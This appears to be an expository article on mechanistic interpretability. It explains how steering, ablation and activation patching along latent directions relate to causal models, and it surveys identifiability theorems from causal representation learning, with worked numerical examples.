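# Finding causal structure in neural networks by intervening on latent directions

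## Networks, latent directions and interventions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training tunes the weights until the function does a task well, such as predicting the next word of a text, but nobody decides in advance what the network will compute on the way from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies those intermediate computations. In one of its methods, researchers change the network's internal state along a chosen direction, let the rest of the computation run as usual, and record what changes downstream. They hope to learn which concepts inside a network influence which others, and which shape the output.

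### Activations and directions

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes this as

a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of numbers that layer l produces, W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ the constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. That vector is the layer's activation for the input in question, and each entry is the value of one neuron. A language model computes a separate activation for every token (a word or a fragment of one) at every layer. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. Write h(x), or simply h, for the activation at one layer and one token position when the network processes input x.

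An activation h with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector d of length one. Moving h along d changes many neurons at once, in fixed proportions. The dot product d·h measures how far h lies along d.

Researchers study directions as well as neurons because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The individual axes of the residual stream also have no special role. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that one could rotate the whole coordinate system there and preserve the computation. In such a space, there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with a neuron.

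The idea that concepts correspond to directions instead goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older language models assigned to words: the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. In its strong form the hypothesis holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions,

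h(x) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ(x) φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the direction for concept i and αᵢ(x) is the strength of that concept in input x. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input about the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along the directions for tallness, peak and pyramid all at once.

A network may well have more concepts than dimensions, and a high-dimensional space can fit them as nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Barez and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis, that networks use this property to represent many more concept directions than they have neurons, but treat it as unproven for large language models because polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways.

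The evidence that networks represent concepts as directions is good but patchy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects findings on both sides. Sentiment, latitude and longitude, and the release dates of books appear as directions in some models, but days of the week form a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition form a spiral. Word analogies are also less reliable than their fame suggests. One set of embeddings solved 75% of the problems on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. Results can also depend heavily on which concept the experimenter looks for. In a network trained on the board game Othello, simple classifiers that looked for black and white stones in the activations reached 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers that looked for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear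 representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. Much of the literature does not specify these and assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools.

### Finding a direction

The usual tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. A linear probe computes d·h and compares it with a threshold, so training it yields a direction d. Training requires labelled examples, and the resulting probe shows a correlation between the activation and the label.

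A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, often many times larger than the number of neurons. Its encoder E turns an activation into a list of strengths z = E(h), its decoder D turns the list back into an activation, and training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute strengths, and it pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a dictionary direction is strongly active and give the direction a name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Identifiability theorems address whether a different dictionary would have fitted equally well. Neither fitting the dictionary nor naming its directions involves an intervention, so the evidence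 at this stage is still correlational.

### Changing an activation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αd.

The number α is the dose. Experimenters often report it as a fraction of the activation's typical length, because a dose of 10 may be enormous at one layer and negligible at another. Some edits combine several directions. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, add Uc, where the columns of the matrix U are directions and c lists the dose for each. They deliberately give the individual columns no meaning.

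Ablation removes something. To ablate a component, such as a neuron or one of the attention heads that move information between tokens, an experimenter overwrites its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. To ablate a direction, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (d·h)d.

Adding m·d to the right-hand side, where m is the average of d·h over many inputs, gives mean ablation.

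An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, takes its replacement from another run of the same network. The experimenter processes a second input x′, saves the activation and inserts it while the network processes x. Copying the whole activation means h′ = h(x′), which is whole-state patching. Copying only the part along d means

h′ = h(x) + (d·h(x′) − d·h(x))d.

Activations can be copied in either direction between a run on an intact input and a run on a corrupted one. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), copying activations at a site from the intact run into the corrupted run gives evidence about whether that site is sufficient for a behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction gives evidence about whether it is necessary.

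Interchange has the advantage of inserting values from activations the network really produces, whereas zeroing or pushing hard can create states that no input would cause. A partial exchange may still create such a state, because it mixes two real activations and the mixture may never occur.

### Networks as causal models

The theory behind these experiments comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model consists of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the outside conditions on which the variables ultimately depend. In a diagram of the model, an arrow from A to B means that A is an input to the function for B.

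A neural network fits the definition of a causal model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the input as the outside conditions, activations and outputs as the variables, and the graph of the computation as the causal graph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the distribution of inputs an explicit part of the model. A different set of prompts therefore defines a different causal model, so an average effect is established only for the prompts tested.

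Pearl writes an intervention as do(Z = z), which means replacing the function that normally computes Z with the constant z and leaving every other function unchanged. Z no longer depends on its usual causes, so its incoming arrows disappear, but it still affects other variables through its outgoing arrows. This is a hard intervention. A soft intervention substitutes a different function, which may still depend on the causes. Zeroing a neuron is a hard intervention, and so is whole-state patching, because the imported activation is constant during the run. Steering is a soft intervention because it shifts the activation by αd but still lets it vary with the input.

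Directions are hard to fit into this scheme. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that standard hard and soft interventions replace the whole function of each variable they touch, so they cannot isolate a quantity that shares its neurons with other quantities. The solution is to rotate the activation space until d is an axis. Then d·h is a variable, and ablating d is a hard intervention on that variable alone. The theory works for any direction, including a meaningless one, so writing the experiment in this notation does not show that the direction represents a concept.

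Pearl also sorted causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung is for questions about association, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second is for interventions, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third and highest is for counterfactuals, such as whether my headache would have gone away yesterday if I had taken aspirin then.

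Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, restate the ladder for language models that refuse harmful requests. The association question is whether activations predict refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y is the model's response. The intervention question is whether p(y | do(h = h′)) differs from p(y). A counterfactual question is what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one, mainly because of confounding, in which two quantities move together because a third causes both. For example, an earlier layer might compute something that causes refusal by one route and, by another, affects the activation that the probe reads.

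Counterfactuals seem easier to test in neural networks than in medicine, because a network can process the same prompt again with everything equal except the edit, while a patient cannot repeat the same day with a different treatment. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Rerunning the network shows what a particular change to the vector would have done, but not whether that change altered the concept of interest and nothing else.

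### A probe that reads what the output ignores

Observation and intervention can lead to different conclusions even in a network with only two hidden neurons. Let the input be s = +1 for a favourable restaurant review and s = −1 for an unfavourable one. The hidden activation is h = s·(1.4, 0.2), and the output is y = 4h₁ − 3h₂. A favourable review gives h = (1.4, 0.2) and y = 5, and an unfavourable one gives h = (−1.4, −0.2) and y = −5.

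Take two perpendicular directions, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, −0.6). For a favourable review u·h = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, and for an unfavourable one it is −1. A probe along u therefore reads the verdict without a single error, and its reading also predicts the output perfectly. Exactly the same is true of v. But the output weights (4, −3) equal 5v, and they are perpendicular to u. Here is what happens when an experimenter intervenes on a favourable review:

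| Intervention | Activation | Reading along u | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 5 |
| Ablate u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 5 |
| Steer along u, dose −2 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 5 |
| Ablate v | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| Interchange along v with an unfavourable review | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | −5 |
| Patch the whole state from an unfavourable review | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 | −5 |

Steering along u reverses the probe's prediction without changing the output, while the interchange along v reverses the output and leaves the probe's prediction unchanged. The input is a confounder because it sets both coordinates, so they vary together in every run without an intervention. Training a probe on more of these activations would therefore give no reason to prefer v to u. The whole-state patch in the last row also reverses the output, but it changes both coordinates, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

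In real networks too, a probe can read information that the model barely uses. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an early language model. A linear probe can read parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information that such probes use had minimal effect on the model's ability to predict words. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe into parts. Ablating the parts that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time. Ablating equally large sets that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, and ablating random sets flipped it 1% of the time.

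*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in the middle layers of image models that count objects. Swapping the activations at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping the activations no longer changed the prediction.

An intervention that has no effect needs to be interpreted as carefully as a probe with high accuracy. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the true answer perfectly, yet steering along its direction produced no ordered response across doses in two experimental arms. The doses were at most 8.6% of the activation's typical length, and in one arm the baseline was no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, so only an increase could have been detected. An effect can also be missed because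 of which output is measured. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a model with a binary label Z in its final state and the scores 0 and Z − 2 for its two answers. The second score is always negative, so the model always gives the first answer. Changing the label changes the second score but not the answer, so an experimenter who records only answers would wrongly conclude that the label has no downstream effect.

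### What is left to discover

Causal discovery normally starts with an unknown causal structure. For example, biologists switch off genes one at a time because nobody has a diagram of which gene regulates which. In a neural network, the weights already specify how neurons affect one another. Geiger and colleagues write that "we already know all the low-level causal facts", and that researchers can measure and set every neuron with perfect precision, which no one can do with a brain or an economy.

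Perturbing single neurons is therefore a strange way to look for causal links. In the example above, raising the first neuron by one unit raises the output by 4, and raising the second by one unit lowers it by 3. These effects are the output weights, which were already known. Bleher makes the general point that interventions on individual neurons reveal their links to downstream neurons and so reproduce the architecture.

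The weights do not show the network's structure at the level of concepts. Someone who reads (4, −3) off the file can see that both neurons affect the output, but not that the verdict reaches the output along v or that the copy along u has no effect on it. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can find the relevant directions by inspection. One approach is to propose a simple causal model of the task and test whether the network implements it. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) note that this requires an expert who already understands the task, so it works for two-digit addition but fails for protein folding. They try to learn the simple model from low-level measurements instead.

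"Causal structure" also has two easily confused meanings in this literature. It can mean causal relations among the things the data describe, or causal relations within the network's computation. These can run in opposite directions. For example, fire causes smoke, but a network that recognises fires in photographs may first detect smoke and use that to detect fire.

Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, mostly studies the world. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes the field's aim as recovering the hidden factors behind data, such as the biological processes behind thousands of gene measurements, and the dependencies among those factors. McGrath and colleagues study the network, and say explicitly that they do not claim networks form causal models of their training data. Geiger and colleagues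 show how the two connect, again using restaurant reviews. The quality of the food, service, noise and ambiance influences what a diner writes, the text sets the activations, and the activations determine a predicted rating. Asking how bad service changes the prediction involves the whole chain, while asking how the network's representation of service changes it involves only the last part. Interventions on activations answer the second question. Their results apply to the world only to the extent that the network has learned the world's structure, and Joshi and colleagues warn that training and architecture can make it learn a different structure.

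Whether such interventions can recover concept-level structure is partly a mathematical question, because different sets of concepts may account for the same observations, and theorems establish which assumptions rule out the alternatives. Each intervention also requires another run of the network, and Bleher puts the number of candidate links between groups of neurons on the order of 3ᴺ for N neurons, or about 3.5 billion for a network of only 20. Researchers can move one direction at a time or many at once, and can choose the directions or draw them at random. These choices may greatly affect how much researchers learn from each run. They also need to decide when to call a result causal, because an edit that changes the output has certainly had an effect, but it takes further evidence to show that the concept the direction is named after was the cause.

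## What theorems say interventions on latent variables can identify

Researchers in causal representation learning have proved theorems about when data determine the latent variables, or hidden factors, behind them. Let Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d) be the latent variables, which influence one another along the arrows of a causal graph. The measurements are X = g(Z), where g is an unknown function that mixes the latent variables. The task is to recover Z and the graph from X. Neural networks seem to present the same problem, where X is an activation and Z is the concepts in it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, g is a matrix whose columns are the concept directions.

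Some ambiguity always remains, because swapping the labels of Z₁ and Z₂ doesn't change the data, and neither does doubling Z₁ while halving its column in the matrix. The goal is therefore to recover the right variables up to permutation and scaling, meaning that their order and units are arbitrary. The theorems also assume unlimited data, so they establish what an experimenter could learn in principle, but mostly not how many samples it would take.

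### Why observation is not enough

In factor analysis, the oldest version of the problem, g is a matrix and the latent factors are independent and normally distributed. Moran and Aragam explain that the solution is not unique, because rotating the factors and applying the opposite rotation to the matrix gives the same distribution of measurements. Extra assumptions can remove this ambiguity. Independent component analysis, for example, assumes that the factors are independent but not normally distributed. A rotation then generally makes them dependent, so only the right solution has independent factors.

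Independence is a poor assumption for concepts that cause one another or tend to occur together. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give the example of a sink and a mirror in a photograph, which are distinct things but often appear together. They model each latent variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some noise of its own:

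Z = AZ + Dε.

Here A contains the weights of the arrows, ε is a list of independent noise terms with variance one, and the diagonal matrix D scales them. Rearranging gives ε = BZ, with B = D⁻¹(I − A). The measurements are a linear mixture of Z, and therefore also of ε. So for any linear model, whatever its true graph, an analyst can treat the noise terms as the latent variables, draw a graph with no arrows, and fit the observations perfectly.

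Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out that the same substitution works for nonlinear models. Interventions act on the true variables, which distinguishes them from the noise terms.

### One intervention on each latent variable

Squires and colleagues assume that the measurements X are a linear function of the latent variables Z, X = GZ, with at least as many measurements as latent variables and the same matrix G in every dataset. One dataset is observational. Each of the others comes from an intervention on a single latent variable, and the analyst does not know which one.

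Let H be the inverse of G (or its pseudoinverse, if G is not square), so that Z = HX. The proof works with the inverse of the covariance matrix of X, known as the precision matrix and written Θ. It equals (BH)ᵀ(BH), which is a sum of d terms,

Θ = r₁ᵀr₁ + r₂ᵀr₂ + … + r_dᵀr_d,

where rᵢ is row i of BH. Each term comes from the equation for one latent variable. An intervention on Zᵢ changes that equation and no other, so subtracting the observational precision matrix from the new one leaves only the new term for Zᵢ minus the old term. If Zᵢ has no causes, both terms lie along the same direction and the difference has rank 1. If it has causes, the intervention normally changes the direction as well, and the difference has rank 2. The rank therefore shows whether the unknown target has any causes.

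Here is their example with two latent variables. Let Z₂ = ε₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, with both noise variances equal to 1, and let the measurements be

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.

In terms of the noise, X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. The variances of the measurements are 20 and 13, and their covariance is −16. Suppose an intervention on Z₂ cuts its variance to 1/4. The variances of the measurements become 8 and 6.25, and their covariance becomes −7. But a model with ε₁ and ε₂ as its latent variables and no arrow between them reproduces all six numbers, so we can't tell from this one intervention whether Z₂ affects Z₁.

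Their example stops there, but a third dataset settles the matter. Suppose someone now makes a perfect intervention on Z₁, which cuts its incoming arrows but lets it vary at random, so that Z₁ = ε₁. The three precision matrices are as follows (Θ₂₁ always equals Θ₁₂):

| Dataset | Θ₁₁ | Θ₁₂ | Θ₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 3.25 | 4 | 5 |
| Intervention on Z₂ | 6.25 | 7 | 8 |
| Perfect intervention on Z₁ | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |

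An analyst who sees only these matrices can recover the whole model:

1. The intervention on Z₂ adds 3 to every entry. That is a rank-1 change along (1, 1), so the target has no causes, and it equals X₁ + X₂ up to scale.
2. The intervention on Z₁ changes the entries by −2, −2.5 and −3. The determinant of the change is 6 − 6.25 = −0.25. It is not zero, so the rank is 2 and this target has a cause, which can only be the other variable. The model without an arrow predicts rank 1 and is therefore wrong.
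3. In the observational matrix, the term for Z₂ adds the same unknown number c to every entry. Removing it must leave a matrix of rank 1, so (3.25 − c)(5 − c) = (4 − c)², which gives c = 1.
4. Subtracting 1 from every entry of the last matrix leaves 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which is (0.5, 1) times its own transpose. So Z₁ = 0.5X₁ + X₂.
5. Subtracting 1 from every entry of the observational matrix leaves 2.25, 3 and 4, which comes from the vector (1.5, 2) = (0.5, 1) + (1, 1). So ε₁ = Z₁ + Z₂, and therefore Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, which is the original equation.

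With more variables, the analyst starts with the datasets whose change has rank 1, sets aside the directions they reveal, and repeats the search in what remains, working down the graph. Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each of the d latent variables is enough to recover the variables, the graph and the targets. They also prove that d interventions are necessary in the worst case, because with any fewer, some models and targets leave the graph undetermined. (For variables that can be observed directly, the worst case is d − 1.) Fewer interventions can still reveal the graph if the targets are favorable. If the only intervention in the example had been the one on Z₁, its rank of 2 would have revealed the arrow immediately, although preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the weights would remain undetermined.

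Soft interventions identify less than perfect ones. Suppose the intervention on Z₁ only halves the effect of Z₂, so that Z₁ = −0.5Z₂ + ε₁. Define a rival variable Z₁′ = Z₁ + cZ₂. Before the intervention Z₁′ = (c − 1)Z₂ + ε₁, and afterwards Z₁′ = (c − 0.5)Z₂ + ε₁. This is a valid model for any c, so we cannot tell from the data whether we have found Z₁ or a mixture of Z₁ and its cause. A perfect intervention would require the effect of Z₂ to be zero afterwards, which leaves only c = 0. For soft interventions, Squires and colleagues can recover only which variables are upstream of which, not which of those are direct causes. Even that requires the intervention to change the weights. If it changes only the variance of ε₁, the difference has rank 1 and the arrow again cannot be detected.

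Recovering what is identifiable in principle can require very large samples in practice. In simulations with five latent variables and ten measurements, errors shrank steadily as the sample size rose from 2,500 to 250,000. Another simulation took its parameters from real measurements of 90,000 lung cancer cells. Its effects were weaker, and recovery was tested with between one million and 100 million simulated cells.

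### Nonlinear mixtures

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that latent variables affect one another linearly, and assumes nothing about their graph or distribution. It uses only the range of values the variables take. It assumes that the mixing function is a polynomial of finite degree that loses no information. An autoencoder with a polynomial decoder of the same degree then recovers the latent variables up to an invertible linear mixture and a shift, if the variables can move freely in every direction within some region.

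An intervention that sets Zᵢ to a constant makes it possible to identify Zᵢ up to scale and shift. The analyst looks for a learned coordinate that is constant throughout the interventional data. This coordinate must have the form a·Z₋ᵢ + eZᵢ + b, where Z₋ᵢ stands for all the other variables. Because those variables still vary in every direction, the coordinate can be constant only if a = 0, so it depends only on Zᵢ. If the intervention merely makes the range of Zᵢ independent of the ranges of some other variables, the theorem guarantees only that groups of variables can be separated from each other, and the variables within each group may remain mixed.

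On data generated by a polynomial mixing function, with six or ten latent variables and one intervention setting each to a constant, the average correlation between learned and true variables was 95–100%. It was 60–80% before the analyst used the constancy condition. Correlations were lower for pictures of two balls, where the latent variables are the balls' coordinates. One intervention per coordinate gave correlations of only 33–43%. Five different settings per coordinate raised them to 77–88%, and nine brought little further improvement. This agrees with another theorem in the paper, which requires many settings per variable when the mixing function is not a polynomial.

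Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no formula for the mixing function or the causal mechanisms. They do assume that the mixing is smooth and invertible, that the number of latent variables is known, and that effects along different paths do not cancel. For two latent variables, an observational dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable identify both the variables and the graph, unless the original and altered mechanisms are fine-tuned to each other. With more than two latent variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. The analyst must also know which pairs of datasets share a target, but not what that target is.

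The pairs are useful because the ratio of their two densities depends only on the target variable, and the analyst can compute it from X. The probability density of the latent variables is a product with one factor for each variable. Two interventions on the same variable change only that variable's factor, so the other factors cancel in the ratio, as does the distortion from the mixing function. The theorem recovers each variable only up to an arbitrary smooth stretching of its scale, which is too little to predict the numerical outcome of an intervention. However, an information-theoretic measure of how strongly one variable influences another is provably the same in every remaining solution.

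Nonlinearity can even help when interventions are soft. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) begins with a linear case in which two models with opposite causal arrows fit the same data. Let U₁ be normal with mean 0 and U₂ = U₁ + noise. One intervention raises the mean of U₁ by 1, and a second raises U₂ by 1. The same data can be described using V₁ = U₂ and V₂ = U₂ − U₁. The first intervention then raises V₁ and leaves V₂ unchanged, while the second raises both. Each intervention has a single target in either model, but U₁ causes U₂ in one and V₂ causes V₁ in the other.

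One identifiability result relies on an assumption called linear interventional faithfulness. Roughly, when an intervention affects a child of its target, adding multiples of other variables to the child cannot cancel the effect. In a linear model, subtracting the parents' contributions always cancels it, so the assumption excludes linear models in which any variable affects another. It can hold if, for example, U₂ depends on the square of U₁. If the mixing function is also polynomial and each latent variable receives at least one soft intervention, the data determine which interventions share a target and which targets are upstream of which others. With a further assumption of the same kind, the data also determine the exact graph. They still don't identify the individual variables, because if U₁ affects U₂, a model that replaces U₂ with U₁ + U₂ can fit equally well. The model can nevertheless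 predict the effects of untested combinations of interventions.

Zhang and colleagues tested that prediction on data from an experiment in which biologists activated one or two of 105 genes at a time. The data covered 8,907 untreated cells and 99,590 treated ones, with the activity of 5,000 genes measured in each. They trained their model on untreated cells and single activations, then used it to predict the effects of 112 double activations. R², the share of variation explained, averaged 0.98 over all 5,000 genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that responded most. The lower figure is more informative, because genes that barely respond are easy to predict. For some pairs the model predicted the wrong subpopulation of cells, possibly because the genes' effects do not simply add up. The model also grouped the targeted genes into seven latent variables, and some of the causal links it inferred between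 them matched earlier findings. These results are good evidence that the model can predict combinations, but they cannot show whether it found the true latent variables of a cell, because nobody knows what those are.

### Several unknown variables at once

Each of these interventions targets one latent variable. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows each intervention to target any number of variables, without the analyst knowing which or how many. The mixing function must be linear, but the causal mechanisms need not be. The main requirement is that the target sets be diverse enough that, when each is written as a column of ones and zeros, d of the columns are linearly independent.

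Suppose there are three latent variables and the interventions target {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. No single intervention isolates a variable, but the analyst can isolate one by combining the interventions' effects on the gradient of the log probability density. Each intervention changes this gradient by a sum of contributions, one from each target. Adding the changes for {1, 2} and {1, 3} and subtracting the change for {2, 3} leaves twice the contribution of variable 1. The analyst does not know which variables each intervention targets, so the algorithm tries many combinations of whole-number weights and keeps those that leave the simplest change.

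If the interventions cut all arrows into their targets and the noise in each mechanism is additive, d such interventions plus an observational dataset identify the latent variables up to permutation and scaling. Under a mild condition on the distribution, they also identify the graph. Soft interventions identify each variable only up to a mixture with its ancestors, and the graph only up to which variables are upstream of which. Researchers had already obtained the same results for single targets, so in theory not knowing the targets doesn't weaken the guarantees.

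The number of weight combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, and the simulations used at most eight. With 100,000 samples per dataset, four latent variables and ten measurements, the recovered graph had on average 0.75 errors in about 3 arrows, rising to 9.7 errors in about 14 arrows with eight latent variables. The learned variables still had an average correlation of 0.87 with the true ones, so the graph deteriorated much faster than the variables did.

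### From latent variables to activations

The interventions in these theorems act on the latent variables before anything mixes them. Steering a language model adds a vector to the mixture, and the experimenter knows the vector but not which latent variables it moves. So it doesn't follow from the theorems that we could compute a model's concepts by steering it along enough directions.

In the two-variable example, changing one neuron changes both latent variables. Suppose X is an activation and an experimenter raises its first neuron by 1. Since Z = HX, this raises Z₁ by 0.5 and Z₂ by 1. To move Z₁ alone, the experimenter would have to add a multiple of (−2, 2), the first column of G. A perfect probe for Z₁ would not help much, because its direction is (0.5, 1), and adding that vector raises Z₁ by 1.25 and Z₂ by 1.5. Choosing the right vector requires knowing G, which the theorems were supposed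 to supply.

Ablation has the same problem. After an ablation along d, d·h is the same for every input. An analyst who followed Ahuja and colleagues and searched for a constant coordinate would find d, whether or not it corresponded to a concept.

The rest of the system also responds differently in a network than in a cell. When a biologist changes Z₂ in a cell, Z₁ changes in response, and the measurement includes both changes. Adding the column for Z₂ to a network's activation leaves Z₁ at that layer as it was, because the network has already computed it, and any consequences appear only in later layers. The theorems would fit only if an experimenter intervened at an early layer, treated some of the variables there as causes of variables at a later one, and measured the later activations. The work of Varici and colleagues comes closest to this situation, since an arbitrary vector probably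 moves many variables at once. But a network's layers are not linear, and eight variables are very few compared with the number of concepts in a language model. Their theorem also requires every intervention on a given variable to alter its mechanism in the same way, whereas two steering vectors will usually push it by different amounts.

An experimenter could instead ignore the latent variables and judge directions by the model's behaviour, but this leaves a large ambiguity. In the restaurant-review network of the previous section, the output does not depend on the direction u, so steering along v and steering along v + 3u change the output equally. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same ambiguity in two language models and five traits. Adding perpendicular vectors to a steering vector, extracting it by another method and testing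 it on varied prompts all failed to single out one direction. The steering vectors did shift behaviour reliably, but the paper objects to inferring from this that such a vector represents a particular concept.

Superposition would create a further difficulty. Every theorem above requires an invertible mixing function, and the mixing function cannot be inverted if an activation linearly encodes more freely varying concepts than it has dimensions.

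Sparse shift autoencoders avoid several of these problems by varying the text instead of the activation. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". These two differ in three concepts and share the rest, and nobody needs to label which concepts differ. If a matrix maps concepts linearly to activations, the difference between the two activations is a sum of the matrix's columns for the concepts that changed. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences, with a limit on the average number of concepts it uses per difference.

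Their theorem has four assumptions:

- Concepts are linearly encoded in the activation.
- The columns for the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than dimensions. Concepts that never change within a pair do not count, which is how the method copes with superposition.
- The changes are varied enough to span the whole space of these concepts.
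- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed between them include changes to all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

Reconstruction alone then recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear mixture. Limiting the number of changes removes this mixture, because any solution that blends concepts needs more nonzero entries on average to describe the same differences. This recovers the true concept changes up to permutation and scaling. Each decoder column is then a steering vector for one concept. Adding it to a text's activation gives the activation that the model would have produced if only that concept had changed in the text. The pairs may change several concepts at once, even all but one.

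Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how strongly the learned dimensions correlated with concept labels, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
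| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender, profession) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is large for correlated concepts in single words, where the experimenters controlled what changed. It is mostly small on real sentences, and the probe, which has the labels, does better throughout. An English-to-French steering vector learned from occupation words also transferred well to words for household objects, but the vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did not.

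The theorem assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many dimensions as there are varying concepts, a number that nobody knows for real text. Increasing the dimensions beyond that number substantially lowered the correlation with the true concepts but made steering more accurate. Accurate steering therefore does not always indicate that the autoencoder has identified the concepts well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al.) describes the practical question as whether the assumptions hold in use and whether the remaining ambiguity is harmless for the task.

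The method also doesn't show which part of a learned direction affects the output. In the restaurant-review network, it would learn the direction of (1.4, 0.2), along which the activation moves when the verdict changes. Adding that vector would change the output, but the theorem gives no way to learn that only the part along v causes the change. The method does not look for causal arrows between concepts either, a gap that *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) notes throughout this line of work on sparsity.

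Chen, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, look for the arrows between latent variables without requiring interventions on single variables. They assume that the number of latent variables is known and that the noise is not normally distributed, except possibly in one component. They also need at least d datasets with the same graph and the same linear mixing but different weights. For each variable, the weights must vary enough between datasets to rule out a fixed relationship among them. The data then determine the graph, and each variable remains ambiguous only with respect to those of its parents that also point to all of its children. Different collections of prompts might provide such datasets. Chen, Liu and Wang apply their algorithm to language models based on evidence that concepts are linear in the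 last layer.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models how concepts at earlier tokens affect concepts at later ones, along with constraints among concepts at the same token. Its method recovered known structures in synthetic data as large as real activations and found interpretable patterns in a real language model's activations. The paper leaves using those structures to choose interventions to future work, so the causal links in the real model are still predictions. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined causal constraints with different training tasks, such as reconstructing the input or filling in masked parts, on the CausalVerse benchmark. How much the constraints helped depended strongly on the task, which gives reason to doubt that a theorem's assumptions alone determine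 how well such methods work. The field has paid little attention to the choice of task.

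## How many experiments are needed, one variable at a time or many at once

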